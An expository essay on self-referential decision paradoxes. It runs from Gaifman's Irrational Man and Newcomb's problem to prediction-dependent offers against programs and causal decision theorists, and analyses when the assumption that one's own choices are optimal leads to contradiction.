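# Self-referential decision paradoxes for agents that assume their own decisions are optimal

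## What does it mean for an agent to assume that its decisions are optimal?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given what it believes and wants. A self-referential decision paradox is a problem in which the payoff of a choice depends on whether that choice is the right one. The philosopher Haim Gaifman (1999) gives an example in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. Adam may take one box holding $10 or two boxes holding $20 in all, and a completely trustworthy stranger promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. If Adam takes one box to win the $100, his choice is profitable and therefore rational, so he forfeits the bonus. If he instead takes both boxes because that now seems the irrational choice, the same reasoning makes that choice rational, and he forfeits the bonus again.

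The stranger has made Adam a correctness-dependent offer, one whose payoff depends on whether the agent's choice is optimal or rational. Such offers are most troublesome for an agent that makes the self-trust assumption, the belief that whichever option it chooses is optimal. Exactly what the agent believes depends on what "optimal" means.

### Expected utility and two senses of "optimal"

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes something. The introductory course text *Modelling Rational Agents* combines the two in the standard way. Suppose option A leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to O₂ if it is in state S₂, and so on. The expected utility of A is then

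EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ),

where Cr is the agent's credence and U its utility.

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.5, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and the cash has 40. At a credence of 0.3, the ticket's expected utility is 30, so the cash is better. The word "expected" is slightly misleading because 50 is a weighted average and the ticket never pays $50.

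An option is optimal if no other available option has higher expected utility. Several options can be optimal at once. For example, at a credence of 0.4, the ticket and the cash both have an expected utility of 40, so the agent may take either.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain, takes the ticket, and the next day is dry. The choice was optimal by the agent's own beliefs but not in fact, because the cash would have left the agent $40 richer. *Modelling Rational Agents* separates these two senses of optimality with a case about ten miners in a flooding mine. The miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer thinks the two shafts equally likely and has enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills one miner. If each survivor counts as one unit of utility, blocking either shaft has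 an expected utility of 5 and blocking neither has 9, so by her own beliefs she should block neither. Yet she is certain that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten, so she is certain that her choice is not optimal in fact.

In the miners case, the rescuer would be wrong to believe that their choice is optimal in fact, and nobody who acts under uncertainty should believe this of all their choices. So the self-trust assumption is plausible only if it means that the agent's choices are optimal by the agent's own beliefs. The two senses coincide when the agent knows exactly what each option would yield, and Adam is nearly in that position because he knows what is in the boxes. An argument can therefore switch from one sense to the other without anyone noticing.

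Whether a choice is rational under Gaifman's definitions can depend on what "better" means. A choice is rational in his strong sense if, for every alternative, the agent believes that the alternative is not better. It is rational in his weak sense if there is no alternative that the agent believes to be better. If "better" means better in fact, the rescuer's choice is rational only in the weak sense. She is sure that blocking one of the shafts is better, but she doesn't believe this of shaft A or of shaft B. Gaifman discusses a case with this structure in a footnote. He thinks the agent needs some further belief about the ranking to justify the third option, such as the belief, which the rescuer has, that it is better than the worse of the other two.

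### Maximising, and believing that one maximises

An agent can maximise expected utility without believing that its choices are optimal. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain maximises by taking the ticket, even if it has no opinion about the quality of its own choices. Rabinowicz makes this point about players in one-shot games in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). A player who wants to know which action is rational has to think about the other players, but need not assume that his own choice will be rational.

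An agent may also believe that it is maximising in a particular decision, and this belief can be false. For example, an agent that misplaces a decimal point, values the ticket at $5 and takes the $40 mistakenly believes that it has maximised. An agent usually forms this kind of belief at the end of its deliberation, after comparing the options.

The belief that one *always* maximises is much broader. An agent can hold it before calculating anything, and it covers decisions whose options the agent has never examined. Game theorists have often built something close to this belief into their models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that in the standard treatment of Bayesian games, where players are uncertain about features of the game such as the payoffs, every player chooses optimally given their information. Game theorists also often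 assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. As Rabinowicz points out, "everyone" includes the player doing the reasoning, so each player knows that he himself acts rationally.

Rabinowicz thinks that theorists of one-shot games could drop this assumption without serious loss and have each player believe only that everyone *else* is rational. It is harder to drop in games with several moves, because a player may have to predict his own later choices to make the present one, and the natural way to predict them is to assume that they will be rational. The case for self-trust is therefore stronger for future decisions than for the decision at hand.

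For a single decision, the self-trust assumption is the agent's belief in the following statement:

For every option a: if I choose a, then for every option b, EU(b) ≤ EU(a).

This does not rank the options. On the ordinary logical reading, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the statement holds automatically for any option the agent does not choose. A much stronger claim would be that whichever option the agent *were* to choose *would be* optimal. That claim is false in the ticket example, because if the agent took the $40, the ticket would still have an expected utility of 50.

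The statement supports inferences in two directions. Its contrapositive lets the agent reason from the values of its options to its choice. If some option is better than a, the agent can infer that it will not choose a. Rabinowicz applies this to a player who knows that he is rational. If the player can work out that an action belongs to no rational solution of the game, he must know that he will not perform it.

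Read forwards, the self-trust assumption lets the agent infer an option's value from the fact that it chooses that option. This direction looks more suspicious than the backward one. Suppose the agent knows that it is choosing the $40. It can conclude that the ticket, the only alternative, is no better. It then believes that no alternative is better, which is Gaifman's strong condition for a rational choice. The agent has met this condition without comparing the options, and it would have met it just as easily by choosing the ticket. If it has also worked out that the ticket is worth 50, its beliefs contradict each other. Löb's theorem bears on such forward inferences. It states that if a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

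### Logical omniscience

An agent can be wrong even about which decision is optimal by its own beliefs, because working that out takes calculation. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if the digit of pi in some astronomically distant decimal place is even. The answer is mathematically determined, but the agent may have no practical way to find it before the offer expires. Decision theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical and mathematical truth relevant to its problem. A logically omniscient agent has a credence of either 0 or 1 that the digit is even.

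Actual agents are not like this. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, observes that people sometimes cannot fully calculate expected utilities or deduce complex theorems, and argues that rationality cannot require methods beyond their abilities. Gaifman imagines a person who calculates reliably but slowly. A quicker friend, who knows his preferences and estimates, finishes the calculation first and tells him that she knows he will choose A. He chooses A without finishing his own calculation. Gaifman finds nothing incoherent in this, because the person has already decided to choose whatever the calculation favours and is only using his friend as a computing device.

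A logically omniscient agent could deduce its choice before making it, without anyone's help, if it knew its own beliefs, utilities and decision rule, and if the rule did not break ties at random. Most of decision theory assumes logical omniscience for convenience, so that theorists don't have to model the agent's calculations. For an agent that reasons about its own choice, the assumption is a substantial premise, because it can supply the knowledge that the forward inference needs.

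### The liar and the truth-teller

Logicians studied this kind of circularity in sentences long before anyone looked for it in choices. An example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If it is true, then what it states is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it states is also correct, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) derives the same contradiction from the variant "this sentence is not true".

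The truth-teller is the sentence "this sentence is true". It can be assumed true or false without contradiction. The encyclopedia uses it to show that self-reference does not by itself make a sentence paradoxical. Gaifman agrees that there is no contradiction, but he regards the truth-teller as no less defective than the liar, because finding out whether it is true requires first finding out whether it is true, without end. In his view, neither sentence has any conditions under which it would be true, so both are neither true nor false (a truth-value gap).

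Gaifman applies this vocabulary to choices, with rationality in the role of truth and irrationality in the role of falsity. A choice falls into the corresponding gap when the agent believes neither that it is optimal nor that it is not. The offer to Adam then corresponds to the liar, and a promise of $100 for choosing *rationally* would correspond to the truth-teller. Self-trust can resemble the truth-teller, since an agent that thinks an option is good because it is choosing that option, and chooses it because it thinks the option is good, may be consistent and still have no reason for its choice.

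### Causal and evidential decision theory

The formula for expected utility weights outcomes by credences in states of the world, which works only if the states are independent of the choice. *Modelling Rational Agents* gives the example of a student who draws up a table with the states "will pass" and "won't pass". In either state the student has more fun by not studying, so the table seems to favour not studying. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether the student passes.

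Decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence between acts and outcomes should count. In causal decision theory, an agent judges an option by what choosing it would cause, holding fixed the facts it can't influence. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by what it should expect given that it chooses that option, whether or not the choice causes the outcome. It therefore weights each outcome by its credence in that outcome given the act, instead of its unconditional credence.

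The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option the agent takes.

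An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already acted, so its choice cannot change the contents. If its credence that the box is full is p, taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000p and taking both has 1,000,000p + 1,000. The second is larger for every p, so the causal agent takes both.

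Both agents can hold the self-trust assumption and be right by their own standards, because "EU" stands for a different quantity in each case. A contradiction that follows from self-trust under one theory need not follow under the other. Newcomb's problem also differs in kind from the offer to Adam. It is a prediction-dependent offer, meaning that its payoff depends on which option someone predicts or computes that the agent will choose, regardless of whether that option is optimal.

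### Why the assumption looks harmless

An agent arguably needs some trust in its own decisions. If it doubted every decision, it would want to check each one before acting on it. But checking involves further decisions, such as which method to use and when to stop. The agent would doubt those too, so each check would need another check and the agent would never act.

Thorstad describes a closely related regress, about how to decide rather than about doubt. Someone choosing how much to save for retirement can first choose a way of deliberating about it. Before that, they can choose a way of selecting among ways of deliberating, and so on without limit. Thorstad adds that the cognitive effort required rises rapidly with each level while the benefits soon diminish, so the higher-level problems look less and less like those real decision-makers face.

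This is a good argument for stopping somewhere, but a weaker one for the self-trust assumption. An agent can stop checking because another check would take more effort than it is worth, and still believe that it gets perhaps one decision in a hundred wrong. The regress rules out only an agent that refuses to act until it has removed all doubt.

A better reason to think the assumption harmless is that it changes nothing in ordinary decisions. If the agent choosing between the ticket and the $40 assumes that whichever option it chooses will be optimal, the two figures are still 50 and 40. If the agent does maximise expected utility, the assumption is also true. It doesn't affect the calculation because the payoffs don't depend on whether the choice is optimal, a condition that a correctness-dependent offer violates.

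## How does an offer that rewards a wrong choice lead to a contradiction?

Gaifman calls Adam's case "the Irrational Man". In his version, option S1 is taking one box for $10, option S2 is taking both for $20, and Mr. Z is the stranger who offers $100 for an irrational choice. Gaifman published an earlier version of the puzzle in 1983 and credits the original idea to G. Schwartz.

Gaifman assumes that Adam believes Mr. Z. to be serious, well informed, perfect in his reasoning and completely trustworthy. This sets aside the questions a real person would ask, such as whether the promise is a hoax and what Mr. Z. means by "irrationally". As Adam reasons in a circle, Gaifman thinks he is failing to act rationally, although he seems to be trying and failing to act irrationally, because a rational choice would be one that, by Adam's own beliefs, brings him the bonus. Whichever option Adam takes,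 he regrets it at once because the other then looks better.

Robert Koons (1992) adapts the puzzle in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*. Rowena lets Columna take either box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100, and promises her another $1,000 if she chooses irrationally. Rowena and Columna are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and both facts are common knowledge between them. If taking A is irrational, it brings Columna $900 more than taking B, so taking A is rational. If taking A is not irrational, it brings her at least $100 less than taking B, so taking A is irrational. Koons concludes that taking A is irrational if and only if it is not irrational.

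The $900 figure comes from subtracting B's $100 from A's $1,000, which assumes that taking B earns no bonus. If both choices were irrational, A would pay $1,000 and B would pay $1,100, so B would still be better. The argument therefore also needs the premise that at least one of the two choices is not irrational.

Defining "irrational" precisely makes hidden premises like this one easier to find. The word could mean that the choice is in fact suboptimal, or that it is suboptimal according to the chooser's own beliefs.

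### When "irrational" means "not optimal in fact"

Suppose a choice is irrational if another option would in fact pay Adam more, including any bonus. Each of the two options is either optimal or not, so there are four ways to label the pair. For each labelling, the table shows what the two options would pay and which of them would then be optimal. Gaifman does not present the puzzle this way, so the table and the proof after it are a reconstruction from his figures.

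| Labelling | S1 pays | S2 pays | Optimal at these payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optimal | $10 | $20 | Only S2 |
| Only S1 optimal | $10 | $120 | Only S2 |
| Only S2 optimal | $110 | $20 | Only S1 |
| Neither optimal | $110 | $120 | Only S2 |

Every labelling leads to a contradiction. For example, if only S2 is optimal, then S1 earns the bonus and pays $110, while S2 pays $20, so only S1 is optimal. The table also shows why Adam goes in circles. Wherever he starts, he soon arrives at "only S2" or "only S1", and each leads him to the other.

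"Neither optimal" also fails because one of any two options always yields at least as much as the other. At least one must therefore be optimal, which is the premise missing from the argument about Columna.

The particular sums don't matter much. Take any finite list of options with basic payoffs v₁, …, vₙ, and let B be the bonus for choosing an option that is not optimal. Let O be the set of options labelled "optimal". Option i pays vᵢ if it is in O and vᵢ + B otherwise. The labelling is consistent if the options in O are exactly the ones that pay the most.

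Suppose the basic payoffs are not all equal and B is at least as large as their spread, the difference between the highest and the lowest. Then no labelling is consistent:

- O cannot be empty, because some option always pays the most.
- O cannot contain every option. If it did, nobody could earn the bonus, so each option would pay its basic payoff, and these are not all equal.
- O cannot leave an option out. With the bonus, that option would pay at least the lowest basic payoff plus the spread, which is the highest basic payoff. No option in O pays more than this, so the excluded option would do at least as well as every option in O and would itself be optimal.

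In Adam's case the spread is $10, and a bonus of less than that removes the paradox. With a bonus of $5, if only S2 is labelled optimal, S1 pays $15 and S2 pays $20. This agrees with the labels, so Adam should take both boxes. A bonus of exactly $10 is too large, because under the same labelling both options would pay $20 and S1 would be optimal too.

With three or more options, a bonus much smaller than the spread can produce a contradiction, because it only has to be at least as large as the gap between the best basic payoff and the next best. The best option must be labelled "optimal", since otherwise it would earn the bonus and beat everything in O. Any option with a lower basic payoff must then lack the label, because with it the option would earn no bonus and pay less than the best. This labelling is consistent only if the next best option, with the bonus added, still pays less than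 the best. Suppose the options pay $0, $15 and $20 and the bonus is $6. The bonus is much smaller than the $20 spread, but the middle option would pay $21 and so be optimal, which contradicts its lack of the label.

Futility Closet's *Rational Self-Denial* (2010) quotes a related puzzle from Roy Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988), based on an idea of Brian Skyrms. A prize is in one of two boxes, A or B, and there is a small bonus for taking B. If the boxes were otherwise equally good, the bonus would make B the only rational choice. But in this puzzle, if B is the only rational choice, the chooser can infer that the prize is in A, and so should take A. Sorensen then raises the bonus to $900, almost the value of the prize, and asks whether it wouldn't be irrational to give up a sure $900. The same reasoning still applies, because someone who knows that the prize is in A does better by taking A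 as long as the prize is worth more than the bonus.

### When "irrational" means "not optimal by the agent's own beliefs"

Gaifman defines rationality by what the agent believes. His strong and weak senses of "rational" each have a negation, so a choice can be irrational in two senses.

- The choice is irrational if the agent believes that some alternative is better. This is the negation of weak rationality.
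- It is non-rational if, for at least one alternative, the agent lacks the belief that it is no better. This is the negation of strong rationality.

An agent with no opinion about whether an alternative is better makes a non-rational choice but not an irrational one. If Mr. Z. promises to reward irrational choices, his promise resembles "this sentence is false". If he promises to reward non-rational ones, it resembles "this sentence is not true". Gaifman finds a paradox in both versions.

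Adam's reasoning goes in a circle if he knows what he believes and values each option by what it would pay if he took it while holding those beliefs. Suppose he believes that S2 is better. Then taking S1 would be irrational and would pay $110, against $20 for S2, so he should believe that S1 is better. But if he believes that, taking S2 would be irrational and would pay $120, against $10 for S1, so he should again believe that S2 is better.

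Adam can't avoid the contradiction by having no belief in favour of either option. If he is sure that they are equally good, neither choice earns the bonus, so S2 pays $20 and the other option pays $10. If he has no opinion, the payoffs are the same when Mr. Z. rewards irrationality, and $120 and $110 when Mr. Z. rewards non-rationality. S2 pays $10 more in every case, so Adam should believe that it is better.

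The results match the rows of the table, with Adam's beliefs in place of the facts, but the consequences are less severe. If "irrational" means "not optimal in fact", Mr. Z. has made a promise that nobody could keep for both options, but if it refers to Adam's beliefs, he can always keep his promise by checking what Adam believes when he chooses. Suppose Adam stops halfway round the circle and takes S1 because he expects the bonus. His choice is rational, so Mr. Z. correctly pays him only the $10, and Adam was wrong to expect more. Adam contradicts himself only if he follows the reasoning all the way round and keeps every belief he forms along the way.

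### Where self-trust enters

On the factual reading, the contradiction does not depend on Adam trusting his own choices. The table contains no assumption about his opinion of them, so anyone who believes Mr. Z.'s promise is already committed to a contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) does derive a contradiction from the assumption that an agent chooses optimally, but the payoffs there refer to which option the agent chooses.

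On the belief-relative reading, self-trust lets Adam avoid the circular reasoning without inspecting his beliefs about the boxes. He can reason that his choice will be rational whichever option he takes, and that Mr. Z. pays only for irrational choices. He will therefore get no bonus, so the options are worth $10 and $20, and he should take S2.

This way out fails because if S2 is the only rational choice, then taking S1 would be irrational, and it seems that Adam could earn $110 by taking it after all. Gaifman compares this with the Strengthened Liar. If someone declares the sentence "this sentence is not true" to be neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what the sentence claims, so it is true after all.

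Gaifman answers that the last step treats the sentence as if it made a claim. The sentence's construction guarantees a truth-value gap, so it makes no claim that the facts could confirm. He answers Adam's reasoning in the same way. Mr. Z.'s promise doesn't describe any condition that a rational agent can use in deliberation, so Adam may believe that S1 is worse than S2, but he cannot infer that taking S1 would meet the bonus condition.

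Gaifman thinks nothing weaker would help Adam. As long as Adam takes the promise into account, he can object to any rational choice on the grounds that the other option would have earned the bonus. The objection fails only if the other option is also rational. But then neither option earns the bonus, and S2 is again the only rational choice because it is better by $10.

Self-trust cannot stop the paradox from returning. Adam believes that *if he takes* S1, then S1 is optimal, but the paradox relies on a claim about what *would* happen if he took S1 against his own judgement. Both this claim and Adam's belief can be true as long as he doesn't take S1. A causal agent has to work out what taking S1 would cause, which it can't infer from self-trust. An evidential agent has the different problem of valuing an option that it may be certain not to take.

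Without self-trust, Adam can have consistent beliefs, but his doubt about himself can cost him money. Suppose he has a credence of 0.3 that taking S1 would count as irrational, and is sure that taking S2 would not. S1 then has an expected utility of 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40, against 20 for S2, so he takes S1. Since he believes that S1 is better, his choice is rational, and he gets only $10 instead of the $20 from S2. But if he noticed that he believed S1 to be better, he would have to lower the 0.3 to 0, which would make S2 look better and restart the circular reasoning. Dropping self-trust therefore doesn't help an agent that knows its own beliefs perfectly.

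An agent that trusts *all* its decisions can also be wrong when no single offer is paradoxical. Bacon (2011) describes problems in which an agent can respond rationally to any one choice in an infinite series, but not to all of them. One of these problems uses a rule modelled on Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences of the form "all the later sentences are untrue".

An agent may be unable to win every prize it is offered, even when none of the prizes depends on whether its choices are optimal. Suppose an agent may press a button at one minute past noon, at half a minute past, at a quarter of a minute past, and so on, so that infinitely many opportunities come before each one. It wins a prize for pressing if it has never pressed before, and for not pressing if it has. Every opportunity therefore has a winning response, but the agent cannot win at all of them. If it wins by pressing,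 it has never pressed before, so it missed the prize at the previous opportunity, when pressing would have won. If it never presses, it misses every prize.

### How a whim can earn the bonus

On the belief-relative reading, someone can collect Mr. Z.'s $100. Suppose Adam believes S2 is better because $20 is more than $10, gives no thought to the bonus, and takes S1 on a whim. His choice is irrational because he believes the other option is better, so he receives $110. If Mr. Z. instead rewards non-rational choices, Adam only needs to lack the belief that his choice is optimal. He could take both boxes for no reason, without any opinion about them, and receive $120.

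Gaifman accepts this result and adds that Adam will probably be surprised to get the money. Without trying to explain how it is possible, he assumes that people sometimes choose from whims, moods or weakness of will, since otherwise calling a choice "rational" would not distinguish it from any other.

Adam cannot plan to win by acting on impulse. Gaifman holds that someone who decides to go by impulse has already made a choice, and that the impulse only carries it out. If Adam decides to follow his impulses because that seems likely to earn $100, he has a reason for what he does, and his choice is rational. The same problem arises if he deliberately tosses a coin.

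Adam might still arrange in advance to become someone who acts on whims. For example, he could take a pill that makes him forget the bonus and then choose S1 on impulse, while still believing that S2 is better. Taking the pill seems sensible, since it leads to $110. Whether the later choice is irrational depends on whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit (2001) rejects David Gauthier's argument that, because it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to keep our promises even when doing so will be worse for us. Parfit holds that it can be rational to cause oneself to have a disposition but irrational to act on it.

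Gauthier's principle, extended to the pill case, leads back to Adam's original circle. If acting on a beneficial disposition is always rational, Adam's whim is rational and earns no bonus. But then the pill didn't benefit him, so the principle no longer justifies the whim, the whim is irrational, and Mr. Z. owes him the bonus. On Parfit's view there is no circle, because taking the pill is rational, the whim is irrational, and Adam gets $110.

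The contradiction remains on the factual reading even if Adam takes S1 on a whim, because his reason for choosing it does not affect whether another option would have paid more. Mr. Z. would still have no correct amount to pay him.

### Which premises the contradiction needs

The factual version needs the following premises, and removing any one of them removes the contradiction:

- Mr. Z. pays the bonus for taking S1 if S1 is not optimal. If he offered it only for taking S2, the labelling "only S2 optimal" would give $10 and $20, which is consistent.
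- "Optimal" takes the bonus into account. If Mr. Z. judged options only by what is in the boxes, S1 would simply be the worse option and would pay $110. Adam should take it, and Mr. Z. would call this irrational and pay him.
- The basic payoffs differ. If each option paid $10, both would be optimal and neither would earn the bonus.
- The bonus is at least as large as the gap between the best and the next best basic payoff.
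- Every option either is optimal or is not. If there is a third possibility, the four rows don't cover every case.

If "optimal" refers to expected payoffs, the paradox also depends on Adam's confidence in Mr. Z. When Adam has credence t that Mr. Z. will keep his promise, the bonus is worth $100t to him. This reaches the critical $10 at t = 0.1, so even modest trust is enough to produce the paradox. Columna's threshold is also 0.1, because her gap is $100 and her bonus is $1,000.

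The belief-relative version needs premises about Adam's mind. He must be able to draw the consequences of his beliefs, as a logically omniscient agent can. If he can't, he might take S1 before noticing that his reason for taking it cancels the bonus. He must also either know what he believes about the options or trust that his choice will be rational. Otherwise he can expect a bonus that he will not get, as in the example with a credence of 0.3.

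Mr. Z. must also be able to tell whether Adam's choice is rational. Gaifman describes a variant in which Mr. Z. decides to reward irrationality without telling Adam, who hears of it from someone else. If Adam believes that Mr. Z. doesn't know he has heard, he can rationally take S1 and let Mr. Z. mistake his choice for an irrational one. This wouldn't work in the original story, where Mr. Z. is all-knowing.

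The last premise is that Adam may use the promise as a reason at all. This is the one that Gaifman rejects.

### Is the game merely inconsistent?

Some people suggested to Gaifman that the Irrational Man is a game with inconsistent rules rather than a paradox. The $100 would maximise Adam's utility, so the promise seems to imply that he will maximise his utility if and only if he acts so as not to maximise it. A game that a player wins if and only if he tries not to win would be just as badly specified.

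Gaifman replies that the promise implies this only if Adam can maximise his utility by gaining the $100, and a rationally choosing agent has no such option. The promise only appears to describe such an option, much as the liar sentence only appears to make a claim, so he calls the promise "inert" rather than contradictory. The game is consistent because Adam can still maximise his utility by taking the $20. The promise doesn't make the situation chaotic either, since Adam still has both options and still prefers $100 to $20 and $20 to $10.

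On the factual reading, the objection is correct. No payout is consistent with the rule, so nobody could run the game as described, and it makes no sense to assume that Mr. Z. always keeps his word. The objection fails on the belief-relative reading, because Mr. Z. can then pay correctly whatever Adam does. Gaifman's definitions are belief-relative, so the objection does not apply to his game.

Even an inconsistent game could be a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a paradox as seemingly sound reasoning from apparently true assumptions that leads to a contradiction. The factual version fits this definition because an honest person with $100 to spare seems able to keep Mr. Z.'s promise.

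The promise is inert only for Adam, and only while he deliberates. An onlooker can understand it, wonder whether Adam will act on a whim and bet on whether he will get the bonus. After the choice, anyone who knows what Adam believed can check whether he has earned it. Gaifman compares this with a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. Moore cannot coherently say that there is a finch in the garden but he doesn't believe it, even when this is true and anyone else could say it about him.

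To support the claim that the bonus is inert, Gaifman reverses the promise. In the Rational Man, Mr. Z. pays $100 if Adam chooses rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. Gaifman argues that if the second box takes some effort to open, Adam should not spend more than $10 on opening it. If he hires someone for $11 to crack it open, he acts non-rationally and loses the bonus. Gaifman concludes that the bonus has no place in Adam's deliberation.

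But the example seems circular. With the $11 fee, S2 leaves Adam $9 before any bonus, and S1 leaves him $10. If only S1 is optimal, S1 pays $110 and S2 pays $9. If only S2 is optimal, S2 pays $109 and S1 pays $10. Both cases are consistent, so the reversed promise doesn't settle which option is rational, just as nothing settles whether the truth-teller is true. Gaifman's conclusion that paying the $11 is non-rational follows only if Adam has already excluded the bonus from his comparison. Excluding it needs an independent justification, and Gaifman offers one in his acyclicity principle, the rule that the reasons for a choice may refer to the options but not to the choosing itself.

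Koons instead argues that a logical paradox lies behind several persistent puzzles in game theory, particularly those about rational agents who try to establish a reputation. He constructs a context-sensitive solution to liar-like paradoxes in general. In such a solution, a word such as "irrational" can apply to different things at different stages of an argument. When Adam concludes that taking S1 would be irrational, he uses the word at a later stage than Mr. Z. did, so his conclusion need not entitle him to the bonus. He would still take the $20, but he could treat Mr. Z.'s promise as meaningful while he deliberated.

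## Does the same contradiction arise when the offer depends on a prediction?

Mr. Z. can pay Adam correctly only if he can tell a rational choice from an irrational one. When an offer depends on a prediction, the payoff depends only on what the agent does or is expected to do, so anyone who can predict the agent's behaviour can make the offer without judging whether it is rational. If the agent is a computer program, they can predict its behaviour by running a copy of it first.

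### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* gives a small example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An artificial agent has two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is deterministic, so its program has exactly one output for this problem. Suppose it is also logically omniscient and knows its own program, so it knows the output before it chooses. Finally, suppose it always takes the option that it values most. There are two cases:

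- The program's output is a₀. Then a₁ pays 1, which is more than 1/2, so the agent takes a₁.
- The program's output is a₁. Then a₁ pays 0, which is less than 1/2, so the agent takes a₀.

In both cases the agent's choice differs from its program's output, which is impossible because they are the same thing. The paper concludes that no agent can comply with standard Bayesian decision theory here. Any certain payoff between 0 and 1, not just 1/2, produces the contradiction.

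An agent that doesn't know the output can avoid the contradiction. If its credence that the program chooses a₀ is p, then a₁ has an expected utility of p. The agent therefore takes a₁ when p is above 1/2 and a₀ when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.7 it takes a₁ and gets nothing, so it was wrong to expect that it would probably choose a₀, but no contradiction arises.

Self-trust makes this ignorance hard to maintain. If the agent knows that its p is 0.7, it knows that a₁ is better by its own beliefs, so by the self-trust assumption it can infer that it will not choose a₀. It must then lower p to 0, which makes a₀ better, and by the same reasoning it infers that it will choose a₀. Only p = 1/2 is stable, because both options are then optimal and the agent can't infer from self-trust which one it will choose. An agent of limited powers can therefore trust itself in this problem, but only while it considers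 both options equally likely.

The paper calls the problem extreme and unrealistic, and uses it because it is simple. But games between rational players have the same features. Each player reasons about what the other will choose, and a player may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

### What an evidential agent does

The contradiction depends on the causal agent holding its program's output fixed while it compares the options. An evidential agent instead expects 1/2 given that it takes a₀ and 0 given that it takes a₁, because in the second case its program has chosen a₁. It therefore takes a₀.

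The evidential agent still prefers a₀ after foreseeing that it will choose a₀, because an agent that took a₁ would be one whose program chooses a₁. A causal critic could object that the agent is giving up 1/2, since a₁ is worth 1 when the program's output is a₀. No agent can collect that extra 1/2, though, because taking a₁ would mean that the program's output was a₁. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* makes the same point about rewards, that in effect a₀ pays 1/2 and a₁ pays 0. Its formal framework doesn't define rewards for options that the agent doesn't take.

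Evidential evaluation doesn't help Adam. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, each of the finitely many options pays a definite amount to an agent that takes it, so there is a highest payoff. In the Irrational Man, S1 pays $10 or $110 depending on whether it is optimal, and whether it is optimal depends on these amounts. The table of labellings already lists what each option pays if Adam takes it, so evidential evaluation leaves all four rows unchanged, and still no labelling is consistent.

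Self-trust can't fix the amounts for an evidential agent, just as it couldn't for Adam. The agent values S1 at $10, so it takes S2 and never finds out that Mr. Z.'s rule would have paid $110 for S1. By contrast, the agent is correct to value a₁ at 0, whether or not it takes a₁.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

The Simplified Adversarial Offer is adapted from the Adversarial Offer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), which needs neither a perfect predictor nor an agent that knows its own program. A buyer may buy one of two boxes, B₁ or B₂, for $1, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, so he cares only about the average amount of money he gets, and he has no way of randomising that the seller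 can't foresee.

Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average. Since each box costs $1, an evidential buyer expects to lose $0.25 by buying one and therefore declines.

A causal buyer treats yesterday's prediction as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy B₁ or B₂, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy nothing. He thinks B₁ contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and B₂ with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it and expects to make at least $0.50.

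The buyer loses money, but no contradiction arises, because his beliefs are coherent and his choice is optimal by those beliefs. The self-trust assumption is therefore true of him. But once he has bought B₁, he thinks B₂ is at least 75% likely to be full, and so worth at least $2.25. If he had foreseen buying B₁, he would have preferred B₂, and he would be caught in the same circle as Adam. Planning to decline doesn't help, because a buyer who is sure he will decline thinks both boxes are probably full. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terminology, none of the three options is ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if a causal agent would still find it optimal after learning that it was going to make it.

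Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story to show that the buyer may pay to avoid his own decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal buyer forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event, expects to lose $0.25 on it, and pays the $0.20 to prevent it. He does so even though he believes that his choice on Tuesday will be optimal by the beliefs he will have then. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

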